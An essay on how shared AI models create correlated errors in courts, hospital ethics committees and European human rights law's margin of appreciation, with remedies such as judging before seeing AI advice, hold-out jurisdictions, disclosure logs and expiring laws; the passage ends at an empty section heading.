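A second human reader is expensive, but a court or hospital could easily consult ten AIs because each opinion costs almost nothing. Begin and colleagues tested how useful ten copies of one model are by having copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet in a simulated market on which of two answers to a question was right. The questions came from a test of common misconceptions, so the result applies more to general knowledge than to forecasts of events.

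The market of ten copies was right 67.6 per cent of the time and a single copy 70.2 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. The ten copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and markets of 20 and 40 copies did no better. The copies were not simply following the market price, because copies that answered separately had almost the same correlation, 0.68, so blind review does little when the reviewers are copies of one another.

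Begin and colleagues tried several remedies. Giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, made ten of them worth about two forecasters, without a clear change in accuracy. Mixing models from different families made ten models worth about 2.2 forecasters. Making the answers much more random raised the figure to 3.4, but accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to 62 because many of the new disagreements were noise.

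### Fifteen models and Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 four-option multiple-choice questions to 15 models from 12 developers, without internet access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5 per cent correctly, and a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3 per cent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

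Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is slightly too harsh. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, which scored about 75 per cent on average. But if the models' errors had been unrelated, the vote would have been right about 98 per cent of the time. Voting removes mistakes that only a few models make, but not those that most of them make. It also gives a model that scores 58 per cent the same weight as one that scores 90, so several weak models that choose the same tempting wrong answer can outvote a strong one.

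Some of the shared errors came from the questions. Among the ten hardest, two depended on a document that the models had not been given, and one contained a misprint in an answer. Others had "both" or "none" as the right answer, while the models tended to choose a concrete option. That tendency could matter in a real dispute, where sometimes neither side's proposal is right.

Someone in a large enough group is nearly always right, and the difficulty is to tell who. If fifteen people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7 per cent of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). Manrique and colleagues found that at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, which is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems for their conclusion that the group collectively "knows" the answer.

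### When panels help

Disagreement within a panel can serve as a warning. All 15 models were right on 95 of the Colombian questions and all were wrong on five. So when the whole panel gave the same answer, it was right at least 95 per cent of the time, which is better than the best model's overall score. A lawyer could accept the unanimous answers and check the rest, about 200 of the 305 questions, though a smaller panel of strong models would presumably split less often. The lawyer would still miss any mistake that all the models made in the same way.

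Another way to improve a panel is to give its better members more weight. Kuai and colleagues had three AI judges decide whether other models had answered exam questions correctly. A simple majority was right 84.7 per cent of the time. Weighting each judge by its past accuracy raised this to 88.1 per cent. Also reducing the weight of judges whose errors overlapped raised it only to 88.2 per cent. Nearly all the gain came from knowing which judges were good, which requires past questions with known answers.

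They also found that an AI judge's approval tended to be less reliable when the judge and the model it judged failed on the same questions. A court that drafts with one model and checks the draft with a closely related one should therefore expect the check to be weakest on the mistakes both models make.

### An ethics committee with one adviser

Many hospitals have an ethics committee that advises on difficult cases. Its members are doctors, nurses and others, often including a chaplain, a lawyer or a member of the public. Suppose a 79-year-old woman has had a severe stroke and depends on a ventilator. Years ago she wrote that she never wanted to live on machines. Now she can't speak, but she seems calm and squeezes her grandson's hand. Her doctors propose to withdraw the ventilator, and her family is divided.

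The evening before the meeting, each of the six committee members describes the case to the same model. Language models appeal to autonomy far more often than people do, so the model might well advise all six to follow her written wish. Writing down their views separately would keep the members from influencing one another, but all six would already have seen the model's advice. At the meeting, each may take the others' agreement as confirmation.

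A committee rarely needs a majority to catch a mistake, because one objection can be enough to start a discussion. Suppose a committee of six receives wrong advice from a model, and each member, judging alone, would have had a 30 per cent chance of objecting. The chance that at least one member objects is then 88 per cent. If reading the model's well-argued answer cuts each member's chance to 5 per cent, the chance of any objection falls to 26 per cent.

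The committee still knows things about the patient that the model hasn't been told. A night nurse may have seen her push a doctor's hand away from the ventilator tube, or brighten whenever a certain song comes on. If seeing this keeps the nurse's chance of objecting at 30 per cent, the chance of at least one objection rises from 26 per cent to 46 per cent. The nurse might also have described this to the model and received different advice from the other members, giving the committee two answers to compare. But a member who knows only what is in the file will probably type in much the same facts as everyone else.

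Members also have to explain their advice to the family, and perhaps later to a court, which gives them a reason to read the model's answer critically. This accountability doesn't by itself produce a different view, though, because a nervous member may feel safer recommending what five colleagues and a respected AI tool also recommend.

The committee's members may also disagree about what the treatment is for. The chaplain may think that a life with some contentment in it is worth prolonging, the lawyer that the woman's written decision should bind everyone, and the doctor that sparing her pain comes first. More medical information would not settle this. If a model sets out all three aims fairly and then recommends one, members with firm convictions will probably still disagree, but undecided members are more likely to adopt its ranking. In a divided committee, the undecided members may settle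 the outcome, and no later medical test will show whether they were wrong.

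## The margin of appreciation in European human rights law

Countries that disagree about abortion or religious dress can each keep their own answer unless an international court stops them. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints that one of the 46 member states of the Council of Europe has broken the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty of 1950. The *margin of appreciation*, a literal translation from French, is the room that the Court leaves each state to settle contested questions in its own way. The idea first appeared in the 1950s, when Greece complained about Britain's emergency measures in Cyprus.

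### A schoolbook in London

In 1971 Richard Handyside, a small London publisher, printed 20,000 copies of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a handbook by two Danish authors for children aged twelve and over. Twenty-six of its 208 pages dealt with sex. Police seized about 1,200 copies, and an English court fined Handyside £50 for possessing obscene books for sale. He lost his appeal and complained to the European human rights institutions in Strasbourg that Britain had violated his freedom of expression.

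Many comparisons were available, since the book had already appeared in Denmark and eleven other European countries. Even within the United Kingdom, a Glasgow magistrate acquitted a bookseller charged over it, and authorities in Northern Ireland took no action.

The Convention lets states restrict expression where this is "necessary in a democratic society" to protect morals, among other aims. In the *Handyside case* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights decided by thirteen votes to one that the English courts had stayed within that limit. The judges found no "uniform European conception of morals" in the laws of the member states. They reasoned that national authorities, through "direct and continuous contact with the vital forces of their countries", were usually better placed than an international judge to say what morals required. In London, seven experts had testified for the prosecution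 and nine for Handyside, with very different views of what the book at issue would do to children.

The judges gave little weight to the fact that other countries tolerated the book. They reasoned that the Convention sets a minimum and never obliges a state to restrict anything, so those countries may simply have faced different conditions. This reasoning is valid, but it ignores the evidence those countries could have provided. Danish children had been reading the book for two years, and its effects on them could have been examined. Hermann Mosler, the only dissenter, argued that the seizures could hardly have been necessary when they missed more than nine copies in ten.

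The Court kept the final say. The margin, the judges wrote, "goes hand in hand with a European supervision", which covers a state's aim, the need for the measure and even the decisions of its independent courts. They also held that freedom of expression protects ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". Handyside lost, but applicants have relied on that sentence ever since. A British publisher brought out the uncensored text in 2014, according to EachOther's *The Little Red Schoolbook*.

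### How wide the margin is

The width of the margin depends mainly on the right at stake, the state's aim and whether European states agree on the issue. The prohibition of torture and inhuman treatment in Article 3 is absolute, so states have no margin to weigh it against other goals. Their margin is wide when they restrict other rights to protect national security, but narrow when the restriction affects the most intimate parts of private life.

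Jeffrey Dudgeon, a gay man in Belfast, benefited from this in 1981. Northern Ireland still made sex between men a crime, and the government defended the law as a protection of morals, as it had defended the seizure of the schoolbook. This time the Court found a violation, by fifteen votes to four, because the law interfered with a person's most private conduct and the great majority of member states no longer had one like it. The judges also noted that the authorities had lately stopped prosecuting consenting adults, and that there was no evidence this had damaged moral standards.

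For most of its history the doctrine existed only in the Court's decisions. In 2012, after complaints from several governments, the member states agreed at a conference in Brighton to write it into the Convention. Protocol 15, which took effect on 1 August 2021, added a sentence to the preamble saying that states have the primary responsibility for securing rights and enjoy a margin of appreciation, subject to the Court's supervision. The Court already worked this way, so the sentence changed little in law, though it gave governments a text to cite. The protocol also made a change that mattered more to applicants, cutting the time they have to complain to Strasbourg after the final national ruling from six months to four.

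### From Rees to Goodwin

Mark Rees, registered as a girl at birth, lived as a man after medical treatment. Britain changed his name on most documents but refused to alter his birth certificate, which he sometimes had to show. Over sixteen years the Court heard four British cases of this kind, all under the right to respect for private life.

| Case | Vote | What the judges found in other European states |
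|---|---|---|
| Rees (1986) | 12–3 for the UK | Some allowed a change of legal sex, but there was no clear consensus |
| Cossey (1990) | 10–8 for the UK | Still too little common ground |
| Sheffield and Horsham (1998) | 11–9 for the UK | In a survey of 37 countries only four refused to change birth certificates, but there was no shared approach to the consequences |
| Goodwin (2002) | 17–0 against the UK | A clear international trend towards recognition |

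From the first British case on legal gender recognition onward, the European Court of Human Rights told Britain to keep its law under review. Christine Goodwin later challenged that law. The state treated her as a man for pension purposes, so she had to pay contributions until 65, while other women stopped at 60. She also feared that employers would learn her history from her records. The Court decided that the trend abroad towards recognition now mattered more than the lack of a uniform approach to the details. It also found that nobody had shown that recognition would substantially harm the public, and Sweden had by then allowed it for thirty years. Parliament passed the Gender Recognition Act in 2004.

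Other states' experience eventually helped to persuade the Court, but the delay was long for earlier applicants. Rees lost in 1986 and Caroline Cossey in 1990, although neither differed from Goodwin in any way that most people would think important. Every member state must now recognise a change of legal sex, so Europeans who think the Court got it wrong have to look outside the Convention system for a comparison.

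### Abortion in Ireland

The margin stayed wide on abortion. Three women living in Ireland, known as A, B and C, travelled to England for abortions in 2005 because Irish law allowed one only to save the woman's life. In 2010 the Court accepted that a substantial majority of member states permitted abortion on much broader grounds, but it ruled against A and B by eleven votes to six. The majority reasoned that European states did not agree on when life begins, and that the rights of the woman and the foetus were too closely connected for a count of abortion laws to decide the matter.

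The six dissenters thought that the majority had looked for consensus on the wrong question. In their view, the Court had to decide whether the woman's health and well-being outweigh the protection of the foetus, and most states had answered that they do. The Court had not been asked whether a foetus is a person. Both sides looked at the same laws, and whether they saw a consensus depended on how they framed the question.

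C, who had been treated for a rare cancer, won unanimously because Ireland gave her no workable way to find out whether she qualified for an abortion under its rule. The rule lasted until 2018, when Irish voters repealed the constitutional ban by about two to one. By then they had heard from many women who, like A, B and C, had travelled to England for abortions, so voters had England as a point of comparison even though no court had relied on it.

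### Agreement among states as evidence

The Court calls agreement among the member states *European consensus*. In important cases its research staff often survey national laws, sometimes recording only each country's answer to one simple question. If a strong majority of states take the same approach, or a smaller majority with a clear trend behind it, that is an argument for reading the Convention the same way.

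A count of the states that already meet a standard matters for two reasons. It supports the Court's legitimacy, because governments that signed a treaty can hardly complain when the Court holds them to a standard that most of them already meet. It may also be evidence of what is right, depending on how the states reached their laws.

Posner and Sunstein (2006), in *The Law of Other States*, used Condorcet's jury theorem to set out the second reason. If many states have adopted a rule because they share a belief, there is good reason to think the belief is correct, provided three conditions hold. Each state must have made its own judgment from its own information, the states must be similar in the relevant respects, and they must have decided independently, without copying one another. On this basis, they gave qualified support to American state courts that consult one another's decisions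 and raised doubts about the Supreme Court's use of foreign law.

Each condition has been hard to apply in Strasbourg. In 2014 a French woman challenged her country's ban on covering the face in public. Only France and Belgium had such a ban, but many of the other states had never considered the question because hardly anyone there wore a full-face veil. The Court decided that the lack of bans elsewhere did not amount to a consensus against them, and France won. Similarity between states was the issue in 2005, when Leyla Şahin, a medical student, challenged a Turkish university's ban on headscarves. Almost no other European state had such a rule, but the Court gave weight to Turkey's particular history of secularism in a mostly Muslim country.

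Independence is the hardest condition to check. The survey in the Sheffield case covered 37 countries, of which 33 allowed birth certificates to be changed and four did not. Suppose that each country had a 60 per cent chance of getting the moral question right and that the two answers were equally likely to be right at the start. If all 37 decided separately, each vote for an answer multiplies the odds that it is right by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote against it divides them by 1.5. A lead of 29 votes then makes the majority's answer about 128,000 times as likely to be right as wrong. If only seven of the 33 decided for themselves and the other 26 copied them, the survey would look the same, but the lead would really be three votes and the odds about 3.4 to 1.

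One defence of the margin is that it gives states less reason to copy each other. A government that expects the Court to enforce the majority's rule may adopt whatever rule it thinks the majority will have, before the Court finds it in violation. If the Court first announces where the consensus lies and warns the state without finding a violation, as it did in Rees and the next two British cases, governments can safely judge for themselves. It is hard to say whether ministers think this way. The defence also depends on the Court acting quickly, since a slow court leaves states to take guidance from each other, and Britain's warnings lasted sixteen years.

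### Minorities and the two uses of the margin

One objection to polycentric government is that local autonomy can protect local wrongs, and Eyal Benvenisti made the corresponding case against the margin in 1999. He largely accepted deference on policies that affect a whole population alike, because voters harmed by a bad policy can remove the government, but a minority lacks that power. If the Court defers to national authorities on the treatment of minorities, it leaves the decision to the majority they complained about. Waiting for a European consensus may not help them either, because majorities also make the laws that form the consensus.

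George Letsas argued in 2006 that judges use "margin of appreciation" for two different ideas. In the *substantive* use, the Court examines the case and concludes that the state has not violated the right because the restriction falls within the right's limits. In the *structural* use, the Court declines to look closely because it is an international court and considers national authorities better placed to decide. A person who loses on structural grounds learns only that the Court won't intervene, whereas a substantive ruling also clarifies the extent of the right.

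The judges in Handyside used the margin in both ways. They weighed the book's contents, its young readers and its low price, and then concluded that English judges "were entitled" to think it harmful. Letsas accepted that judges must draw the boundaries of rights but criticized the structural use, especially where it rests on a lack of consensus, because a person's rights then depend on what majorities in other countries think. The distinction also matters for finding errors, because a substantive ruling is some evidence that a law is acceptable, while a structural ruling is almost none. A government that copies a law because it "survived Strasbourg" may therefore be wrong to assume that the court found it acceptable.

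Defenders of the margin have answered its critics in several ways. Tripkovic (2021), in *A New Philosophy for the Margin of Appreciation and European Consensus*, disputes the assumption that human rights exist independently of human practices. If rights ultimately rest on social practices and on several values, it makes sense for a court to consult those practices and to allow more than one balance between the values. Tripkovic argues that this need not weaken the protection of minorities. McGoldrick, in *A Defence of the Margin of Appreciation*, would extend the doctrine to the United Nations committee that supervises the worldwide treaty on civil and political rights, because the reasons for it apply equally there.

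One reply to Benvenisti is statistical. Suppose that a third of European states deny some minority a fair trial, another third censor one, and the rest invade a minority's privacy. Two-thirds of the states still respect each right, so a court that follows the majority will protect all three. This works only if prejudices differ from state to state. Prejudice against Roma, for example, has been common in much of Europe, so the majority may well be wrong about their rights. The second part of the reply is that, even then, a biased state's own verdict is no better than a biased majority's. That seems right, but it supports consensus more than it supports the margin. If neither can be trusted, judges have to rely on moral argument.

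### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, the leaders of nine countries, led by Italy and Denmark, joined the argument over how much discretion states should have. In a public letter, they complained that the Court had interpreted the Convention so broadly in migration and extradition cases that it protected the "wrong people". In December, 27 states called for rights to be rebalanced. *The Chisinau Declaration on the ECHR and Migration* (Gauci, 2026), which reports a panel discussion among lawyers, credits Britain with helping to bring the process back inside the Council of Europe, where the language became milder.

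All 46 foreign ministers adopted the Chişinău Declaration by consensus in Moldova on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe. EIN's *New Council of Europe declaration clarifies ECHR interpretation* reproduces the full text. In the declaration, the governments welcome further development of the margin of appreciation and observe that there may be "a range of different but legitimate solutions" under some articles. They say that where national courts have weighed a deportation against family life by the Court's own criteria, the Court should need strong reasons to replace their view with its own. They also reaffirm that the ban on torture is absolute, that they must obey judgments against them, and that individuals may complain to the Court.

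Much of this restates existing case law, and *Soft Words, Hard Borders* (Jha, 2026) describes the Declaration as changing nothing in strictly legal terms. Gauci's panellists were more worried. Earlier declarations had dealt mostly with procedure, but this one set out how governments would like the Court to read particular rights, and it was issued while relevant cases were pending. The panellists feared that the margin, which traditionally let states choose among legitimate policies, was becoming a way to avoid scrutiny.

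The first big test came on 24 November 2026, in complaints against Poland, Latvia and Lithuania, all signatories of the letter of the nine. In 2021 and 2022, while Belarus was pushing migrants across their borders to destabilise them, the three states had sent people back there without examining their requests for protection. The European Court of Human Rights' *Responding to realities of instrumentalisation of migration at Belarus border* (2026) summarises the rulings. States have no margin of appreciation under Article 3, and the Court did not create one, but it reduced what a state must check in this situation. Before sending someone back, officials have to identify people who are evidently vulnerable, such as children or the sick, and those with specific grounds to fear immediate serious harm. They do not have to ask whether the person could seek asylum in Belarus.

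The Court ruled against Latvia over the children and the relatives with them. It ruled for Lithuania, by eleven votes to six, against a group of Cubans, although Lithuania had granted them refugee status in 2023 (Heri, 2026, *On Instrumentalizing Migration*). Heri thinks the judgments were clearly meant to accommodate the states' concerns, and Amnesty International, in *Europe* (2026), called them a devastating blow to the prohibition of torture. The Declaration's influence is harder to establish, because the Court had already sided with Spain in 2020 over mass returns at a border fence.

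The Declaration complicates the use of consensus as evidence. The 46 ministers shared an interest in closer control of their borders and agreed on one text after months of bargaining. If many of their states now pass similar deportation laws, a later survey will show broad agreement, but much of it will come from a single negotiation.

### If ministries and the Court use one model

Shared advice from an AI model could produce the same effect without any negotiation. Suppose that in the birth certificate example 33 ministries had each followed the advice of the same model, which is right 95 per cent of the time, while the other four countries decided independently with a 60 per cent chance of being right. The 33 would then count as one opinion, with odds of 19 to 1 that it was right, and the four dissenters would reduce those odds to 3.75 to 1. A judge who took the 33 laws for separate judgments,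 each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, would put the odds at 128,000 to 1.

The doctrine would then work against the few states that had formed their own view. When most states agree, the margin narrows, and a state that stands apart is more likely to lose. The Court used this reasoning in 2008 against England and Wales, which, together with Northern Ireland, were alone in Europe in indefinitely keeping the DNA profiles and fingerprints of people never convicted of anything. The ruling was unanimous and probably corrected a real mistake. But suppose that one model had advised every other interior ministry that indefinite storage was reasonable, and that only Portugal had deleted the records of innocent people. Portugal could have kept its rule, since states may protect people more than the Convention requires. A Portuguese citizen who moved to Germany and complained about storage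 there, however, would have had the practice of almost every state in Europe against them.

Kanstantsin Dzehtsiarou, cited in *Minority Rights between the European Consensus*, has observed that the Court usually turns to consensus when the law before it departs from commonly accepted standards. Counting states' laws in this way can identify outliers, but not an error that nearly every state shares, whether the states inherited it from a common religion or got it from a common adviser.

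The Court's survey could go wrong as well. A researcher who has to compare 46 legal systems in dozens of languages has good reason to use a language model, and would probably produce a more complete survey with one. The danger lies in the choice of what to compare. Suppose the question is whether a country lets transgender people change their legal sex. A yes-or-no table would have correctly listed France as a yes. For years, though, French courts in practice required medical treatment that would very probably leave the person sterile. In 2017 the Court held that this condition violated the Convention. A survey that left out the condition could have been accurate in every entry and still omitted the issue the Court had to decide.

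A model that treated the condition as a routine medical detail would probably leave it out of the survey for the same reason it raised no objection when a ministry asked it to review the law. Models might also misread unusual laws, as they misread the unusual contracts in Arbel and Hoffman's experiment. The survey could then record the one country whose law differs as having the same law as the others, and all seventeen judges would start from the same error.

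Others can submit their own surveys of national laws to the Court. In the Sheffield case, Liberty, a British campaign group that intervened as a third party, submitted a survey that judges in both the majority and the minority discussed. A lawyer in the country concerned would spot a wrong entry at once. These checks weaken if the campaign group, the government and the Court's researchers all compile their surveys with the same model.

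States still have legal room to differ. The Court said in Handyside that the Convention never requires a state to restrict a freedom, so even a very strong consensus on a restrictive rule would not oblige any state to adopt it. They have less room where rights conflict, because a state that gives journalists more protection gives the people they write about less privacy, and may lose a case as a result.

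An individual applicant brings direct experience of a law's effects, which a survey of laws doesn't contain. Goodwin knew what it was like to hide her pension record from an employer, and she didn't need an adviser to tell her that something was wrong. She complained even though other applicants had already lost three cases, and the British government had to defend its rule with reasons in public. An applicant may draft a complaint with the same AI model that the ministry used for advice, and its output may be that the law is reasonable and the case hopeless. Some applicants will then give up, but others will go ahead because the harm is happening to them.

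The person harmed must also have a right to complain. The first applicant in the Polish case won because he had already applied to the Court in Strasbourg, and its interim order was in force on the day Poland sent him back to Belarus. Zaruchas (2026), in *A Passive Trap*, explains why others fared worse. Over four dissents, the Court treated Polish guards who merely stopped people from crossing at unauthorised points as passive, so the people on the other side were outside Poland's jurisdiction. They therefore had no claim against Poland under the Convention for being kept out, however strong their reasons for wanting to enter.

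## Ways to keep some judgments independent of a shared model

Christine Goodwin contradicted the official view because the law was hurting her, and nobody had planned for her to do so. Institutions can plan for disagreement by keeping some decisions independent of the model that advises on the rest. Every way of doing this takes time or money or reduces accuracy, and researchers have tested only a few.

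### Judging before seeing the advice

The simplest remedy is for a judge to read the file and write down a provisional ruling before opening the model's answer. This helps guard against becoming "anchored" to an AI response, a risk that Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges* warns about. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes software that would enforce this order for accountants by hiding the AI's output until they have entered an estimate and a confidence level.

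Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge three mock criminal cases. Each came with witness statements and the verdict of a supposed AI system, which contradicted the witnesses in one case. In that case, 66 per cent of the people who judged before seeing the AI's verdict were right, compared with 37 per cent of those who had already seen it. The people who had judged first then saw the wrong verdict and could change their answers. After that, 43 per cent of them were right, which was not reliably better than the other group's 34 per cent at the same step.

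The order also mattered when the AI was right. Of the people who had seen its verdict, 63 per cent judged both of those cases correctly, compared with 35 per cent of those who judged alone.

AI advice also influences professionals. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, first alone and then after seeing an AI's estimate. Their final answers gave a weight of 0.55 to their own first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's, and the AI's influence grew under time pressure. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on psychiatric violence risk in which none of three measures meant to interrupt automatic acceptance of AI advice reduced its influence.

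So writing down a view first doesn't keep the final decision independent, but the record is useful even if the judge later abandons that view. In the case the AI got wrong in Agudo and colleagues' experiment, two in three people disagreed with it in their first judgments, but a majority failed to reach the right answer in their final ones. If fifty courts kept their provisional rulings, someone could make the same comparison for real questions. This would work only if judges formed those rulings honestly, and a busy judge might type in a token answer to unlock the screen.

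The recorded judgment also has to be kept from the model. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had doctors paste their own diagnoses into GPT-4 along with the case. Although the researchers had instructed GPT-4 to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view, its diagnoses overlapped fully with the doctor's in 48 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent when it had not seen them. The doctors' average scores were similar whether the AI came first (85 per cent) or second (82 per cent), and lower without it (75 per cent).

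In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter separation. A person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. They tested this by recombining more than 41,000 existing human judgments on subjects such as skin cancer and fake videos. The method beat ordinary AI advice on all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, and needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

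When the AI was wrong, however, the method did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice. People who had already reached the right answer kept it 80 per cent of the time after seeing wrong advice. The second person, judging afresh, rejected the AI's mistake only 47 per cent of the time, because people tended to get the same cases wrong as the AI, even without consulting it.

### Jurisdictions held out

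A federation could also keep a few members from using the shared adviser at all. These *hold-outs* would serve as a deliberate comparison group.

Suppose that fifty jurisdictions face a question with two possible answers. The adviser is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and 49 jurisdictions follow it. One hold-out decides alone, is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and makes mistakes unrelated to the adviser's. It can disagree with the rest in two ways:

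- the adviser is wrong and the hold-out is right: 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04
- the adviser is right and the hold-out is wrong: 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19

When the hold-out disagrees, the adviser is therefore wrong only about 17 per cent of the time (0.04 / 0.23), so the other 49 would usually be right to dismiss the dissenter.

With three independent hold-outs, the chance that the adviser is wrong and all three are right is 0.05 × 0.8³, or 0.0256. The chance that the adviser is right and all three are wrong is 0.95 × 0.2³, or 0.0076. So when all three disagree with the adviser, it is wrong about 77 per cent of the time, and dismissing them would usually be a mistake. Each dissent multiplies the odds that the adviser is wrong by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each agreement divides them by 4. If two hold-outs dissent and the third agrees, the chance that the adviser is wrong is back to 17 per cent.

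| Hold-outs, all dissenting | Chance that the adviser is at fault | Share of the adviser's errors on which all dissent | Extra errors per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 80% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 46% | 64% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 77% | 51% | 0.45 |
| 5 | 98% | 33% | 0.75 |

The last column shows how the hold-outs increase errors. Each is wrong 20 per cent of the time instead of 5, so three of them raise the average number of jurisdictions in error per question by 0.45, from 2.5 to 2.95. The benefit is that all three dissent on about half of the adviser's errors, but on fewer than one in a hundred of its right answers.

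The value of the three hold-outs depends on how much sooner their dissent gets a wrong law corrected. If a wrong law lasts ten years when nobody challenges it, the hold-outs' extra errors add 4.5 jurisdiction-years of wrong law per question. On 2.56 per cent of questions, all three hold-outs are right and the other 47 jurisdictions are wrong, so each year by which dissent shortens the error prevents an average of 1.2 jurisdiction-years of wrong law per question. The hold-outs are therefore worth having if their dissent brings the correction forward by almost four years.

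These figures assume that the hold-outs' errors are unrelated. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual correlation between human forecasters' errors, which is at least a rough guide. If a common cause gives three hold-outs' errors a correlation of 0.1, the adviser is wrong in only 51 per cent of the cases where all three dissent. At a correlation of 0.3, the figure is 32 per cent. Three neighbouring states with the same party in power and the same law schools would therefore be a poor choice of hold-outs.

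Courts can already withhold algorithmic advice in randomly chosen cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge deciding on bail received a computer's risk assessment in a random subset of hearings. The judge agreed with its recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but was no more accurate. The analysis assumes that advice in one case did not affect the judge's decision in the next. That assumption is reasonable when the advice is a few numbers about an arrested person, but less so when it comes from a language model, because the judge might pick up the model's way of arguing and apply it in unaided cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) argues that a judge's responsiveness to an algorithm also depends on how researchers design the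 trial. Withholding advice from whole courts avoids some of this difficulty but requires many more courts.

*Staggered adoption* is a milder version. All jurisdictions start using the adviser, but in random order over several years, so the late starters serve as a comparison. Once the last one joins, no hold-outs remain to expose an error introduced by a later update. Rotating the hold-outs would solve that. If three of the fifty jurisdictions abstained for two years at a time, each would have a turn about once in 33 years. But officials who had relied on the model for decades might be out of practice or might have absorbed its views.

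Some federal judges already avoid AI, though nobody planned this as a safeguard. According to Northwestern University's *Federal judges report broad adoption of AI tools* (2026), about 20 per cent of the surveyed judges formally prohibit AI in their chambers and another 17.6 per cent discourage it. Judges who ban AI can notice errors that their colleagues accept, but they probably differ from those colleagues in other ways too, so comparing their rulings won't isolate the model's effect.

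### A different model, or none, for the reviewer

Buying the reviewer's model from another company costs little and seems to make the review independent. Suppose a trial court's model and an appeal court's model are each wrong on 5 per cent of yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes were unrelated, the appeal court's model would repeat only 5 per cent of the trial court model's mistakes and get the other 95 per cent right.

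In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.42. If two such models are each wrong on 5 per cent of questions, both are wrong on 0.05² + 0.42 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 2.2 per cent. The second model then repeats 45 per cent of the first one's mistakes, nine times as many as a court would expect if it assumed that models from different companies err independently. Kuai and colleagues found that GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from three rival companies, were among the models that chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

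A second supplier is still worth having, since it would catch 55 per cent of the mistakes, far more than asking the first model again would. It may catch more in practice, because mistakes in the answer keys inflate the measured correlations. It would help least with a moral leaning that all the suppliers share.

A stricter rule would bar reviewers from using the same tool as the lower court. In the earlier example of an appeal, a reviewer without the tool left 6 per cent of cases wrong, compared with 9.75 per cent for a reviewer who shared it. Reviewers would need to know which tool the lower court used, and comparing product names is unreliable because two products may run on the same model. The rule also conflicts with short lists of approved products like New York's, which might often leave an appeal judge with no permitted alternative.

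Reviewers who avoided a shared model would lose useful help. Ho and Martin asked Claude Fable 5 whether a federal agency had answered the objections to one of its decisions. In 18 minutes the model found the 88,800 public comments, read more than 500,000 words of them and wrote a useful memo. But Ho and Martin also found that it had opened only the top ten results of each search. A judge who read only the polished memo would not have known this, and an appeal judge using the same model could easily have missed the same comments.

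Appeal courts could compromise by having one judge in three work without the tool. By the figures above, a lone dissenter is usually wrong, but the other judges on the panel hear the dissenter's reasons and can check them. When a single jurisdiction dissents, the other 49 might never check its reasons.

### Disclosure and logs

Disclosing the use of a model helps others judge how much weight to give to agreement, though it does not make any decision more independent. If forty courts reach the same conclusion and 37 of them have disclosed that they adopted one model's draft, a reader can count those 37 as one opinion, for a total of four.

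Existing rules deal mostly with lawyers, and they conflict. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) describes orders by individual American judges that require lawyers to disclose their use of generative AI, and sometimes to name the tool and explain how they used its results. New York's courts decided against requiring disclosure because lawyers already answer for everything they submit, according to the rule's reasoning as quoted in Pospis Law's *New York Courts’ New Rule Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026). For courts' own work, California Courts (2025) proposed a label or watermark on public documents if AI generated a substantial portion of them.

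A label stating only that AI was used gives people little information. As UNC Law Library points out, legal search engines have used AI to order their results for decades, so a lawyer who must disclose "any use of AI" may not know what to declare. To trace a shared error, people would need to know which model and version a judge consulted, what the judge asked, and whether the judge had formed a view beforehand. Ho and Martin recommend that courts record the model and version, because a later update may make an answer impossible to reproduce. With such logs, a court that learned of a fault in one version could search for the rulings in which judges had consulted it.

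The logs would contain judges' unfinished thoughts, and Ho and Martin warn that an AI company could adjust its strategy in a lawsuit if it could see the judge's prompts. Courts would therefore have to keep the logs themselves and perhaps publish only totals, such as how often each court followed a model's recommendation. Even totals might embarrass judges, who could then ask their questions on their own phones instead.

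### Laws that expire

A *sunset clause* ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature votes to renew it. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, for its regulatory agencies, and most other states soon copied it. Several later dropped theirs, partly because the reviews took so much of legislators' time. An expiry date helps against laws that survive because nobody reviews them. It helps much less against errors from a shared model, because legislators who ask the same model whether to renew a law will probably get the same advice that led them to pass it.

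Expiry would be more useful if it depended on evidence from outside the model. In *Randomizing Law*, Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin (2011) propose self-executing experiments. Legislators who disagree about a law's effects agree to try it in randomly chosen places, and the result automatically changes the law. For example, a new rule on foster care might apply in half of a state's counties and lapse after four years unless injuries to children there had fallen by a tenth relative to the other counties.

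Legislators would still have to choose what to measure, and if they all asked the same model, their experiments might all overlook the same harm. Laws that protect an unpopular minority should not expire in this way, because each renewal would need votes from the majority they were meant to restrain.

### A place for courts to test models

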